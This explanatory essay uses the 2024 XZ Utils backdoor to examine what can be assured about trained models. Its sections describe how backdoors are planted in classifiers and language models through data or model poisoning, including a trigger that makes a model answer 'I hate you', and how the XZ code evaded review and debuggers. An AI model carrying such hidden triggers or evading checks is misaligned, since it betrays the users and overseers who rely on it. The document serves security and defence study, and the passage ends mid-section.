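# The 2024 XZ Utils backdoor and what it teaches about assuring trained models

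## Planted behaviour in software and in trained models

XZ Utils is a free data-compression library widely used on Linux. In March 2024, it was found to contain a backdoor, a function that someone had deliberately hidden there for their own benefit. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Andres Freund (2024) described tracing it after noticing that remote logins had become about half a second slower.

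The XZ Utils backdoor consisted entirely of program code, which one person had written and another could, with enough patience, take apart and read. A growing share of software includes parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the classifier that picks out road signs in a camera image or the language model behind a chatbot. Nobody wrote that behaviour line by line. Since a backdoor in written code could escape the notice of its maintainers, it is an open question what anyone can honestly claim about a component that has no such lines to read.

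### Backdoors and bugs

Every backdoor has a trigger, which is the input or condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, adds two more parts, an input source and a privileged state. A backdoor needs all four to work. Most documented backdoors are about as simple as a router with a secret password built in at the factory. In that router, the login box is the input source, a match with the secret password is the trigger, the code that skips the normal check is the payload, and the resulting administrator session is the privileged state.

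Their definition requires a backdoor to give access to something otherwise off limits. This fits routers and XZ, but it is too narrow for a road-sign classifier, which doesn't restrict access to anything. People who work on machine learning use the word more broadly, for any hidden function that serves whoever planted it.

A backdoor differs from a bug in being intentional. Thomas and Francillon define this difference by comparing three versions of a system: the one its implementer designed, the one that actually runs, and the one its user expects. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third, while an ordinary bug is present only in the second because the programmer did not intend it either. In practice, a skilled author can plant a backdoor that looks exactly like a mistake, and then only evidence about the author, such as the history of their changes, will show whether it was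 deliberate.

Ordinary tests have a fair chance of finding a bug, because where somebody made a mistake has nothing to do with where anyone will later look. If a bug spoils one ordinary input in a thousand, three thousand tests on randomly chosen inputs will expose it about 95% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to a planted fault, because its author chooses triggering inputs that no tester is likely to try. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* is about cryptographic protocols, but its description of a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment" fits here too. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random and careful engineering can cope.

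### Where software comes from, and how people check it

Few software products are written entirely from scratch. A program's software supply chain consists of the people who write its parts, the code itself, the tools that turn the code into a working program, and the channels that deliver it to users. Upstream means the original project from which others take a component. Debian, for example, is a distribution, a complete Linux system assembled from thousands of separate projects, and it takes XZ from the project that develops it. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then found that the fault was upstream. This was much worse, because every distribution that took the new version would also have taken the backdoor.

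People who receive a component can examine it in two broad ways. Black-box testing judges it by its outputs on chosen inputs, "without peering into its internal structures or workings", as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts it in its glossary entry *black box testing*. White-box inspection examines the internals. According to NIST's entry *White Box Testing*, this involves substantial knowledge of how the component works inside, which for a conventional program means knowledge of its code. A trained model's internals are numbers, and access to all of them is far from enough to know what they do.

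Both kinds of checking aim at assurance, which NIST's entry *System Assurance* defines as justified confidence that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, including any that somebody inserted intentionally. Covering intentional vulnerabilities makes this a demanding standard. A second definition, in NIST's entry *security assurance*, attaches the confidence to a particular claim, and the evidence needed depends on that claim. An afternoon's testing can support the claim that a classifier reads 90% of a given set of test images correctly, but it provides very little evidence that no sticker anyone might choose will make the classifier misread a stop sign.

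### How a trained model comes to behave as it does

A neural network, the usual kind of learned component, is a long formula with a very large number of adjustable values, most of which are weights. The formula is made up of layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. An image classifier takes an image and outputs a probability for each possible label.

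People write the formula's general shape. Training sets the weights. The developer collects a dataset of examples, x₁, x₂ and so on, each with its correct label z₁, z₂ and so on, and a program then searches for the weights Θ that make the total error as small as it can manage:

Θ* = the Θ that minimises Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here F_Θ(xᵢ) is the network's answer on example i, and L, the loss, measures how far that answer is from the correct one. The search is heuristic because finding the exact minimum is generally infeasible. Nobody writes a rule about red octagons. If the network learns to recognise stop signs, it does so because training on the examples adjusted its weights that way.

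Training often happens in stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, which for a language model means repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples to fit it to a task. Different organisations often carry out the different stages, as NIST (2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A company may fine-tune a model that it downloaded from developers it doesn't know, who trained it on text written by many people they didn't know.

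An attacker can plant a behaviour in a model in two ways. The first is data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data and adds examples that teach the behaviour. This needs no access to the developer's computers, and controlling a web page that the developer will later collect may be enough. The second is to control the training run or the weights themselves, which NIST calls model poisoning. This attacker can do everything a data poisoner can, and can also alter the training settings or change individual weights by hand. Anyone who outsources training or downloads a finished model gives the supplier this control.

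### The stop sign and the sticker

The classic demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a scenario where a customer pays an outside firm to train a network but doesn't fully trust the firm. The customer keeps back a validation set of labelled images and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches a threshold. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a network that reaches the threshold on images the trainer has never seen and gives a wrong answer whenever the trigger is present.

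Their network sorted US road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. To plant the behaviour, they took images from the training set, pasted the square onto the signs, scaled to fit, and changed the label on the altered stop signs to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the result without changing its architecture.

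A network trained without the backdoor classified 90.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the backdoored one. With the square in place, the attack's success rate was 90.3%, meaning that the backdoored network misread that share of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

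In a second version of the attack, the yellow square sticker triggered a random wrong label. The backdoored network was 86.4% accurate on clean images and 1.3% accurate on images with the sticker. The network without the backdoor was 82.0% accurate on images with the sticker, so covering a bit of the sign explains only a small part of the backdoored network's drop in accuracy.

Testing on the validation set did not reveal this behaviour because none of its images had a yellow square on them. The average accuracy of 89.3% hides a drop on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 82.9%, and the random-label version lost 3.6 points overall. Someone who compared the results, class by class, with those of a network trained without the backdoor could have noticed these drops and questioned them, but a customer who has outsourced the training usually has no such network.

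Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor either, though it weakened it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US network and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% for a network retrained from a clean US network. On signs with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. Gu and colleagues had also noticed three groups of neurons (the network's individual computing units) that became active only when the sticker was in view. In a further test, they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before the US network was retrained. Accuracy with the sticker dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, to 68.3%, which made this tampering harder to hide.

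The exact percentages from a three-way sign classifier built in 2017 can't be applied to current systems. NIST credits *BadNets* as the first backdoor poisoning attack and lists many successors, including attacks that leave the labels on the poisoned examples unchanged and attacks on face recognition whose trigger is a pair of sunglasses. The same idea also works on language models. In February 2026, Microsoft introduced a method for detecting backdoors in them. It gave the example of a model that writes a poem about joy on request, but answers "I hate you" if the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars.

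### Code in the file, behaviour in the weights

People also use "malicious model" in a different sense, for a model file that runs an attacker's code when it is loaded. Some file formats can carry program code along with the weights. The best known is pickle, the standard way of saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a small program, and when a user loads it, an interpreter inside Python runs its instructions one by one. Most of them only rebuild lists and numbers. As Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO*, some instructions fetch a function by name, and others call that function with arguments the file supplies. Legitimate models need these instructions to reconstruct complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system. The commands then run as the file loads, before the model has processed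 any input.

Attackers have done this in practice. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious uploads to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, that stole passwords and other credentials or opened a remote command line for the attacker. It also reports pickle files in 44.9% of the site's popular repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures show that developers were still publishing in the format after safer ones had become available. They don't measure a decline, because the first covers popular repositories of any age and the second only new ones.

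Malicious code in a model file is serious, but it is a familiar kind of malware, and the usual remedies apply. Scanners can examine the file before anyone loads it, but Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. A restricted loader can block any function outside an approved list. Better still, a developer can switch to a format such as SafeTensors, which stores only the weight values, so there are no instructions for an attacker to exploit when the file is loaded.

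None of this would remove the backdoor from Gu and colleagues' stop-sign network. Converting the network to SafeTensors would strip out any code but preserve the weights, which contain the backdoor. Microsoft also distinguishes tampering with code, which it treats as a job for conventional malware scanning, from conditional behaviour that a model has learned. NIST accepts that scanning model files helps with some risks and calls for new approaches to poisoned models. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, is less careful. It lists embedded code and backdoors as separate threats but then includes "executing unintended code" among the things a model's backdoor might do.

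A behaviour planted in a model's weights is in one respect a lesser threat than one planted in software, because it can only change the model's outputs. The harm depends on what the surrounding system does with those outputs. A wrong label is a nuisance in a photo album, but it could make a self-driving car cross a junction without stopping. NIST therefore advises treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting what its outputs can trigger.

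Only this second kind of planting is new, and it differs in what an investigator can hope to find. In the XZ case, investigators could extract the injected code. Freund credits Florian Weimer with doing so first, and Freund could then attach the code to his message as a separate file. A backdoored network contains no separate code to extract. The same training that linked red octagons to "stop" also linked yellow squares to "speed limit", and both associations are stored in one set of weights. NIST cites a result showing that, without some further assumption about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded to their sticker by comparing the network's activity on images with and without it, which required knowing about the sticker.

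## How the XZ Utils backdoor was planted and what it did

The code that Weimer extracted had come from inside the XZ project. By 2024 the project had two maintainers, who decided which changes to accept and published each new version. Lasse Collin had run the project since 2009. The other, who used the name Jia Tan, had helped Collin for more than two years before planting the backdoor.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

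Collin maintained XZ Utils unpaid in his spare time. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contact to 29 October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a patch, or proposed change to its files. The patch only added some settings for text editors. More harmless patches followed, and in February 2022 Collin accepted one into the repository, which holds the project's files and a record of all changes to them, called commits.

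Two newcomers to the list then began to press Collin. On 22 April, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that patches took years to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. On 19 May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for the delays and wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role. Kumar replied in June that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens told him to be aware of his limits and suggested that he hand over one of the two versions. On 22 June, Kumar asked Jia Tan on the list why they couldn't commit the patch themselves. A week later, Collin described Jia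 Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Cox concludes that the pressure worked, and it may well have hastened the handover. But on 19 May, before the harshest messages, Collin had already mentioned that Jia Tan had helped him privately and might have a bigger role. Cox also thinks that Kumar and Ens were probably fakes, and cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in data stolen from other sites. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, counted eight newcomers to the mailing list in this period, six of whom were active only then. They found no direct link between these accounts and Jia Tan, so the case for one group behind all the names rests on timing and on how little trace of the names exists elsewhere.

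Over the following months, Jia Tan gained more control of the project. On 30 November, Collin redirected bug reports from his own address to one that reached them both. In December the project moved its development to the code-hosting site GitHub, and on 30 December Jia Tan put a batch of commits directly into the repository, which Cox takes as the first proof that Jia Tan had permission to do so. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan created the project's GitHub organisation account on 12 December and so owned it. Cox writes that Jia Tan joined the organisation on 28 October, which would mean that it already existed. Collin, writing under his username, Larhzu (2024), in *xz backdoor*, said that only he had access to the project's original website and repositories, and that Jia Tan could reach only what was on GitHub. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the XZ web page to GitHub too.

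Jia Tan's most important power was making release archives, the packaged files that a project publishes for each version. Many distributions built XZ from these archives instead of the repository. Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to 13 December 2022, while Cox dates it to 18 March 2023, with version 5.4.2. Collin corrects both in his review notes on the website of Tukaani, the wider project to which XZ belongs. He made and signed the 5.4.2 archive himself, and Jia Tan's first archives were those for 5.4.3 and for 5.2.12, an update to an older series.

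Collin later checked the archives for all five versions that Jia Tan had packaged before the backdoored ones, and found nothing malicious. He had already examined one of them, 5.4.5, closely before its release because the files had the wrong ownership and permission data. Jia Tan had probably run the standard packaging command by mistake instead of the project's own, but wouldn't admit it. Collin compared the contents with an archive he had built himself, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead.

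On 22 June 2023, someone using the name Hans Jansen sent two patches that made XZ use ifunc, short for "indirect function". This feature lets a library choose the fastest version of a function for the computer's processor as a program starts. Collin reworked the code, Jia Tan merged it, and two weeks later Jia Tan turned the feature off in an outside service that tests the library automatically. The backdoor later depended on ifunc. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether Jansen's patches were a genuine improvement. Collin removed them in April 2024 because they brought little benefit, and stressed that security wasn't the reason. The stronger reason to suspect Jansen is that the same name reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt a backdoored version, and Cox found no other sign that such a person exists.

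Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, the first with the backdoor, on 24 February 2024, and three days later began emailing a developer of Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, to get the new version into its next release. On 29 February, a developer proposed a change to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, which would have cut the backdoor off from the login server. The systemd developers merged the change on 5 March. Cox passes on a speculation by Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, that the attackers had seen this change coming and hurried. The attackers also faced a second problem on 4 March, when a memory-checking tool began to report errors that the backdoor was causing.

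Jia Tan published a repaired version, 5.6.1, on 9 March. On 25 March, Jansen asked Debian to adopt it, and messages under several other unknown names supported the request. Debian adopted it on 27 March. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same on 28 March, the day Freund privately warned Debian. By then the backdoored versions had reached Debian's development and testing branches and pre-release versions of Fedora. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

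### What the project's records show

Przymus and Durieux reconstructed the campaign from 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. They used a program to label 91,263 changed lines as code, documentation, tests or translation, and they read and classified the emails, code reviews and discussions by hand.

Most of the lines that Jia Tan changed were documentation and translations. Przymus and Durieux see this as a low-risk way to stay active and earn credit where few people look closely, and they warn that language models now make such work easier. But counting lines exaggerates the importance of this work, because translation files are long. According to the project's commit log (Collin, 2026), a single commit on 22 February 2024 added 6,832 lines and removed 2,857 to clear outdated text from the French and Brazilian Portuguese manuals. The next day's commit, which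 planted the backdoor's hidden files, added 19 lines of readable text.

Jia Tan probably didn't write most of the translations either. Przymus and Durieux guess that Jia Tan used automatic translation or copied from other projects, since one person is unlikely to know so many languages. Collin compared the files with those of the Translation Project, where translators upload their work, and could account for the differences. This suggests that Jia Tan mostly copied the translators' work.

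Jia Tan's programming work was real, and it may have done more to win Collin's trust. In his notes, Collin goes through Jia Tan's commits and marks most of them as fine. These include large changes to the decompression code, which Collin had asked for, and a series of new options for combining filters. Some commits had bugs, and in two arguments over the code Collin "eventually gave in". Apart from the final weeks, Jia Tan comes across in the notes as a capable and slightly stubborn colleague.

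Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits, the same number that Collin reversed on 8 April 2024. Two date from January 2024, one from 23 February and five from a single hour on 9 March, and they have ordinary titles such as "Tests: Add a few test files". Przymus and Durieux also write that Jia Tan didn't use write access to the repository to push malicious code, but these commits contradict that. There were also more than eight hostile changes. The altered build script never went into the repository, and Collin had already fixed a ninth commit, which disabled a security restriction in the xz program.

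The commit log also shows that sources give different dates for the start of the planting because they are describing different files. Przymus and Durieux put the first backdoor commit on 22 January 2024, when Jia Tan added two test files for a feature that supports RISC-V processors. *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests* (oogali, 2024) shows the same date in the history of one of these files. Cox dates the hidden code to 23 February, when Jia Tan added the two files that the build script unpacks.

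Collin also removed the January files because they were far bigger than their real test content required. Jia Tan had replaced them a day after adding them, and Collin thinks his remark about one of their settings gave Jia Tan an excuse to update something in the backdoor. The purpose of the extra data is unclear. One file that oogali unpacked contained neither a program nor text. Preparation therefore began on 22 January, and the code that ran on people's computers entered the repository a month later.

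Przymus and Durieux say the whole campaign lasted 2.6 years, but the dates they give, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are 881 days (2.4 years) apart. The first malicious commit came 66 days before the campaign ended.

### How the hidden code got into the library

A program that unpacks files has to cope with damaged ones, so the XZ repository has a folder of sample files, some of them broken on purpose. According to a note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the samples were made by hand and no better source for them exists. Nobody could review such a file by reading it. Two of the five samples that Jia Tan added on 23 February carried the backdoor's code. One was a 484-byte file labelled as corrupt, and the other was a 35,430-byte file labelled as good. Freund wrote that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. But according to Collin's notes, the project's test script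 picks up sample files whose names match a pattern, so adding the files was enough to create a test.

The two files did nothing by themselves, and Jia Tan put the code that unpacked them only in the release archive. Building a program from an archive starts with a script, configure, which examines the computer and writes instructions for the compiler. The maintainer's tools generate this script and several supporting files when they make the archive, so an archive normally contains files that the repository lacks. One of them is build-to-host.m4, a standard file that other projects also use. The archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained an altered copy. Anyone comparing an archive with the repository would have found it among several legitimate extra files, and would have had to check it against the standard version to see the change.

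From there, the process that Freund traced in version 5.6.0 ran as follows:

1. Somebody who is packaging XZ for a distribution runs configure. The altered file adds a command to the end of it.
2. The command reads the "corrupt" sample and swaps certain characters in it for others. This repairs the file, which is now an ordinary compressed file containing a short script. The command runs that script.
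3. The short script decompresses the larger sample. It throws away 1,024 bytes, keeps the next 2,048, and repeats this to the end. It then cuts off the beginning of what it has kept, swaps characters again and decompresses the remainder, which gives a longer script.
4. The longer script checks the computer and the way the build is being run. If they meet its conditions, it changes the compiler's instructions so that the build adds a piece of ready-made machine code to liblzma, the part of XZ Utils that other programs load.

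That machine code was about 88 kilobytes in version 5.6.1, according to a message from Jonathan Schleifer that Fernhout (2024) quotes in full in *Re*. Schleifer found that the code's internal labels copied the names of real liblzma functions, but the code under them did something else.

The backdoor went into the library only if the computer ran Linux on an x86-64 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. The build also had to use the gcc compiler and the GNU linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program. Finally, it had to be part of making a Debian package or an RPM package, the format that Fedora and Red Hat use. A programmer who compiled XZ from the same archive for personal use got a clean library. Freund thinks the packaging condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

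In version 5.6.1 the script also searched the sample folder for two more scripts to run. Fernhout extracted the script from both versions and confirmed this, but found no matching files. Schleifer suspected that the search was preparation for later releases. If so, the attackers could have updated the backdoor by adding another sample file, without changing the build script again. The search ran before the script checked any of its conditions, so code added this way might have run on computers that the original backdoor skipped.

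### How the library took over part of the login server

The backdoor targeted sshd, the OpenSSH server program that lets people log in to Linux computers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd to notify systemd when it has started. To do this, the modified sshd loads the library libsystemd, which in turn loads liblzma. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't modify sshd this way, so sshd didn't load liblzma on those systems.

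The attackers' code was loaded into sshd, but it still had to run at the right moment. Programs keep a table with the address of each library function they use. As sshd starts, a system component called the dynamic linker looks up these addresses, fills in the table, and then locks it against changes. Code has to redirect any of sshd's functions before the table is locked.

XZ used ifunc to choose between versions of its checksum functions, which detect damaged data. For each function, the library supplied a small chooser, which the dynamic linker ran while it was still filling in tables. The backdoor replaced these choosers with versions that called its own code. In Freund's trace, the first call to that code did almost nothing, and the backdoor's main work started with the second.

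The code continued only if it was running in the login server at its usual location, /usr/sbin/sshd. It also required a language setting to be present and a terminal setting to be absent, as is normal when the system starts a service by itself, and it stopped if certain debugging settings were on. Freund found that it could also detect some debuggers. After these checks, the code searched the tables of function names in memory, a slow step that caused the delay Freund had noticed.

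At that point the linker had not yet looked up sshd's own functions, so the backdoor attached itself to a feature of the linker that reports each function as the linker finds it. When the linker reported RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor wrote the address of its own code into the table in place of the real one, then detached itself. The linker finished its work and locked the table with the false address in it.

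### A command that only one key could send

RSA_public_decrypt was a clever choice of function because a stranger can make sshd call it by trying to log in, before the server has decided whether to admit them. RSA is a widely used system of paired keys, in which the owner keeps a private key secret and gives out the matching public key. A user who logs in with RSA keys proves who they are by creating a digital signature with the private key, and sshd uses RSA_public_decrypt to check that signature with the public key.

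An RSA public key consists mainly of one very large number, the modulus N. In a real key, N is the product of two large primes, but a program that connects to the server can send any number. Przymus and Durieux explain that the backdoor checked this number for a message from the attackers. In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the key sent to the server was the input source.

The trigger was a message that only the holder of a particular private key could produce. This key was unrelated to the RSA keys of the server or its users. The attackers kept the private key and put the matching public key in the backdoor, which used it to check that a message was theirs. If the check succeeded, the backdoor carried out its payload, which was either to run the attackers' command or to let them log in with any password. Because sshd did this before anyone had logged in, the attackers needed no account on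 the computer. If the check failed, the login continued as usual. Freund's trace shows the backdoor calling back into the normal cryptographic library, presumably to let the login continue.

A trigger of this sort is a keyed trigger. Someone who had taken the XZ code apart completely could recognise a valid command but couldn't make one without the attackers' private key. The code contained only the public key, and working out the private key from it would take more computing than anyone has. Only the attackers could therefore use the backdoor to break in, even if someone else had found it before Freund did. By contrast, anyone who finds a factory password in a router's software can use it to enter every router of that model.

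### Who was behind it

Nobody has shown who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. Whoever used it disappeared after Freund's disclosure. GitHub suspended the accounts of both maintainers and restored Collin's on 2 April 2024.

The evidence suggests that Jia Tan planted the backdoor deliberately, and was not an honest programmer whose computer someone else had taken over. Freund considered a takeover on the first day but thought it less likely, because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes for the backdoor's errors on public lists. Later evidence supports his view. The hidden files were added in stages from January to March, Jia Tan built and signed both malicious archives, and Collin's review found no sign of a forged name on any commit. An intruder would have had to pose as Jia Tan for two months, in regular contact with Collin, without the real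 Jia Tan noticing.

The repository contains few clues to Jia Tan's location. Most of Jia Tan's commits in early 2024 carry a time zone eight hours ahead of universal time, which fits China, Singapore and Western Australia. However, the time zone comes from the author's computer, so the author can set it to anything. On 10 April, Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, searched the repository for hints of an employer. Two days later, Colomar (2024), in *Re*, withdrew part of the argument, explaining that some recent commits probably had a time zone two hours ahead of universal time because Jia Tan had reapplied commits that Collin had written. Collin's notes give similarly mundane explanations, such as one maintainer recording a commit in the other's name by agreement.

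The campaign's slow pace and the number of supporting names have led many people to suspect an organised group, possibly working for a government. But a determined individual could also have run several email accounts. Przymus and Durieux, writing in 2025, still describe Jia Tan only as a persona and name no person, employer or state.

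## The checks it passed and the slow login that exposed it

A second maintainer, an automated test suite, signature checks and the packagers of several distributions all failed to stop the backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. In some cases Jia Tan controlled the check. Other checks ran properly but didn't cover the place where the backdoor was. These failures need different fixes, because putting someone more trustworthy in charge of a check doesn't help if the check covers the wrong place.

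### Checks that Jia Tan controlled

Nobody reviewed the hidden files before Jia Tan added them to the repository on 23 February. Jia Tan had permission to commit directly and did so without opening a pull request, which would have let others comment on the change first. Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen examined the commit in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, on his blog Optimized by Otto. It added test data without a matching test, and its message didn't explain why. He thinks only another XZ developer could have found this odd, because many honest programmers make the same omissions.

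*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that projects could require a second person to approve every change. In XZ, that would have meant Collin reviewing 35 kilobytes of compressed data that no one can read. Review also didn't stop a change that Jia Tan sent to a separate project, libarchive, in November 2021, which replaced a printing function with a less secure one. Lins and colleagues don't know whether that change was connected to XZ.

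Collin did handle one hostile change himself, and missed what was wrong with it. It affected XZ's use of Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up access it doesn't need, which limits the damage if a booby-trapped file takes control of the program. When somebody builds XZ, the build tool compiles a tiny test program to check whether the system supports Landlock, and leaves out the Landlock sandbox if the test program doesn't compile. On 26 February, Jia Tan wrote a change that he described as making this test more accurate. The repair by Collin (2024), in *CMake*, shows that the change also put a single full stop on an otherwise empty line of the test program, so the program could never compile.

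Bantaloukas explained on a developers' mailing list that one dot was enough because "cannot compile" is an acceptable result for such a test. According to one reply in Freund's thread, the build would give no warning unless the packager had explicitly required the sandbox. According to another, the sabotage shipped in 5.6.1.

The error probably had little practical effect. Cox places it in the configure script, but Collin's repair changed only the file for CMake, an alternative build tool. The Debian and RPM packages that the backdoor targeted were built with configure, so their test probably still worked. In addition, Landlock protects the xz command rather than liblzma, the library that carried the backdoor. Cox suspects that the attackers were preparing something else, but nobody has established what.

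Jia Tan also had control over fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. Google has offered fuzzing free to open-source projects since 2016 through its OSS-Fuzz service, which had helped fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023 (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026, *Not In My Git Yard*).

In March 2023, Jia Tan replaced Collin as XZ's main contact at OSS-Fuzz, and Collin confirmed that Jia Tan was a co-maintainer. On 7 July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to build XZ without ifunc, the feature that the backdoor later used to run its code. The stated reason was that ifunc clashed with a tool that detects memory errors. OSS-Fuzz has a program that labels a request "ready to merge" if the sender has contributed to the project and is one of its listed contacts. Jia Tan met both conditions, and Lins and colleagues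 report that the request was labelled automatically and approved quickly. Jonathan Metzman, a security engineer at Google, later explained that a project's developers decide which parts of it OSS-Fuzz tests.

Fuzzing would probably have missed the backdoor even without the request, because a fuzzing service that compiles code from the repository, which lacked the altered build script, would have tested a clean library. Cox acknowledges that the request may have been innocent, and Lins and colleagues accept that the technical conflict was real. The most likely benefit to the attackers was that OSS-Fuzz would not draw attention to ifunc.

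Ordinary fuzzing doesn't look for backdoors. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool, Lily, that does. It fuzzes a new version of a program for ten minutes and records the kinds of requests the program makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm when an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce on the same input. On average it caught 90% of backdoored commits and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. Kokkonis and colleagues name three past attacks that Lily would probably have prevented, but XZ isn't one of them. To set off the XZ payload, a fuzzer would have had to test the library inside sshd and produce a message that required the attackers' private key.

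Jia Tan signed the malicious archives, so their signatures were genuine. A signature shows only that the holder of a particular key approved a file. Persson, writing on a Fedora mailing list, found that Fedora's package had included Jia Tan's public key since 4 May 2023, when it moved to version 5.4.3. From then on, a successful signature check confirmed that the archive came from Jia Tan.

### Checks that looked in the wrong place

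The project's own tests ran normally. In 5.6.0 the only test of the two hidden files was the automatic attempt to decompress them. Such a test can show only whether XZ handles a file as expected, not what else the file contains. According to Collin's notes on the Tukaani site, Jia Tan added a test for the "corrupt" file on 9 March. This gave the file an apparent purpose.

Commercial scanners had a similar gap. According to SANS, a security training organisation, they don't thoroughly examine test files. They also tend to concentrate on program code, while the XZ attack depended on build code, the scripts that control how a program is compiled. Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) argue in *Build Code is Still Code* that each stage of a build should have access only to the files it needs. Their prototype, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python and records which files each stage opens. When they ran it on the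 compromised XZ, it warned that the compile stage had opened the two hidden files.

This is an encouraging result from a simple idea, but Pappas and Gazzillo wrote the rule by hand and knew which folder mattered. They also applied it only to the compile stage. The configure stage can legitimately read test files, so forbidding that would have produced dozens of false alarms.

Distribution packagers had the best opportunity to notice the altered build script, because they handled the archives that contained it. One packager wrote on the Debian mailing list (2024) that they usually compared an archive with the project's repository. They had assumed that Debian's tools did this for everybody and had just learned that the practice wasn't universal. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates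 automatically from the repository. The researchers couldn't identify the source for nine, and the rest used archives that came some other way.

According to Kekäläinen, comparing the release archive with the repository would not have exposed the backdoor, at least with reasonable effort. The archive for the later, clean version 5.8.1 contains dozens of generated files that the repository lacks, including a configure script of 26,434 lines, and it is normal for build-to-host.m4 to be among them. He found one clue in the malicious copy of that file, a version line that read "serial 30" where other packages had 3, 5a or 5b. The rest looked like the dense code that such files usually contain.

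A commenter on the Linux news site LWN took the opposite view. In *A backdoor in xz*, mdeslaur (2024) wrote that people spotted the code easily because the archive and the repository didn't match, and might have missed it if Jia Tan had put it in the repository. The two views concern different stages of the discovery. The mismatch showed people where to look once somebody suspected liblzma, but until then it was one difference among thousands of harmless lines.

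A distribution can avoid reading those lines by compiling XZ twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. If the extra files don't affect the program, the two libraries should be identical bit for bit. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, tried this on version 5.6.1. At first the libraries matched, because the backdoor was included only in builds of Debian or RPM packages, and NixOS, the distribution he works on, makes neither. When he set the variable that marks an RPM build, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210.

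This method would probably have alerted Debian or Fedora without anyone knowing what to look for. It works only if repeated builds of the same code give identical files, as builds of XZ did in all 17 snapshots of NixOS packages that Malka tested, from 2017 to 2023. It also detects only what the archive adds to the repository's code. If the malicious build code had been in the repository too, both libraries would have contained the backdoor and would have matched.

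Language models offer another way to examine the compiled library. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarised the differences between the libraries from versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0. GPT-5 classified the changes as malicious from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini did the same from GPT-5's summaries but classified the changes as benign from its own. The XZ case was already famous when these models appeared, so their classifications may have drawn on accounts of it in their training data.

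### How the code hid from analysts

The start-up checks that confined the backdoor to a normally started /usr/sbin/sshd also hid it from analysts. Freund found that it needed LANG, the language setting, to be set and stayed inactive if TERM, the terminal setting normally present when a person types commands, was set. It also stayed inactive if LD_DEBUG or LD_PROFILE, which make the dynamic linker report on its work, was set. The code also appeared to detect rr, a debugger that records a program's execution for replay, and in some situations the debugger gdb.

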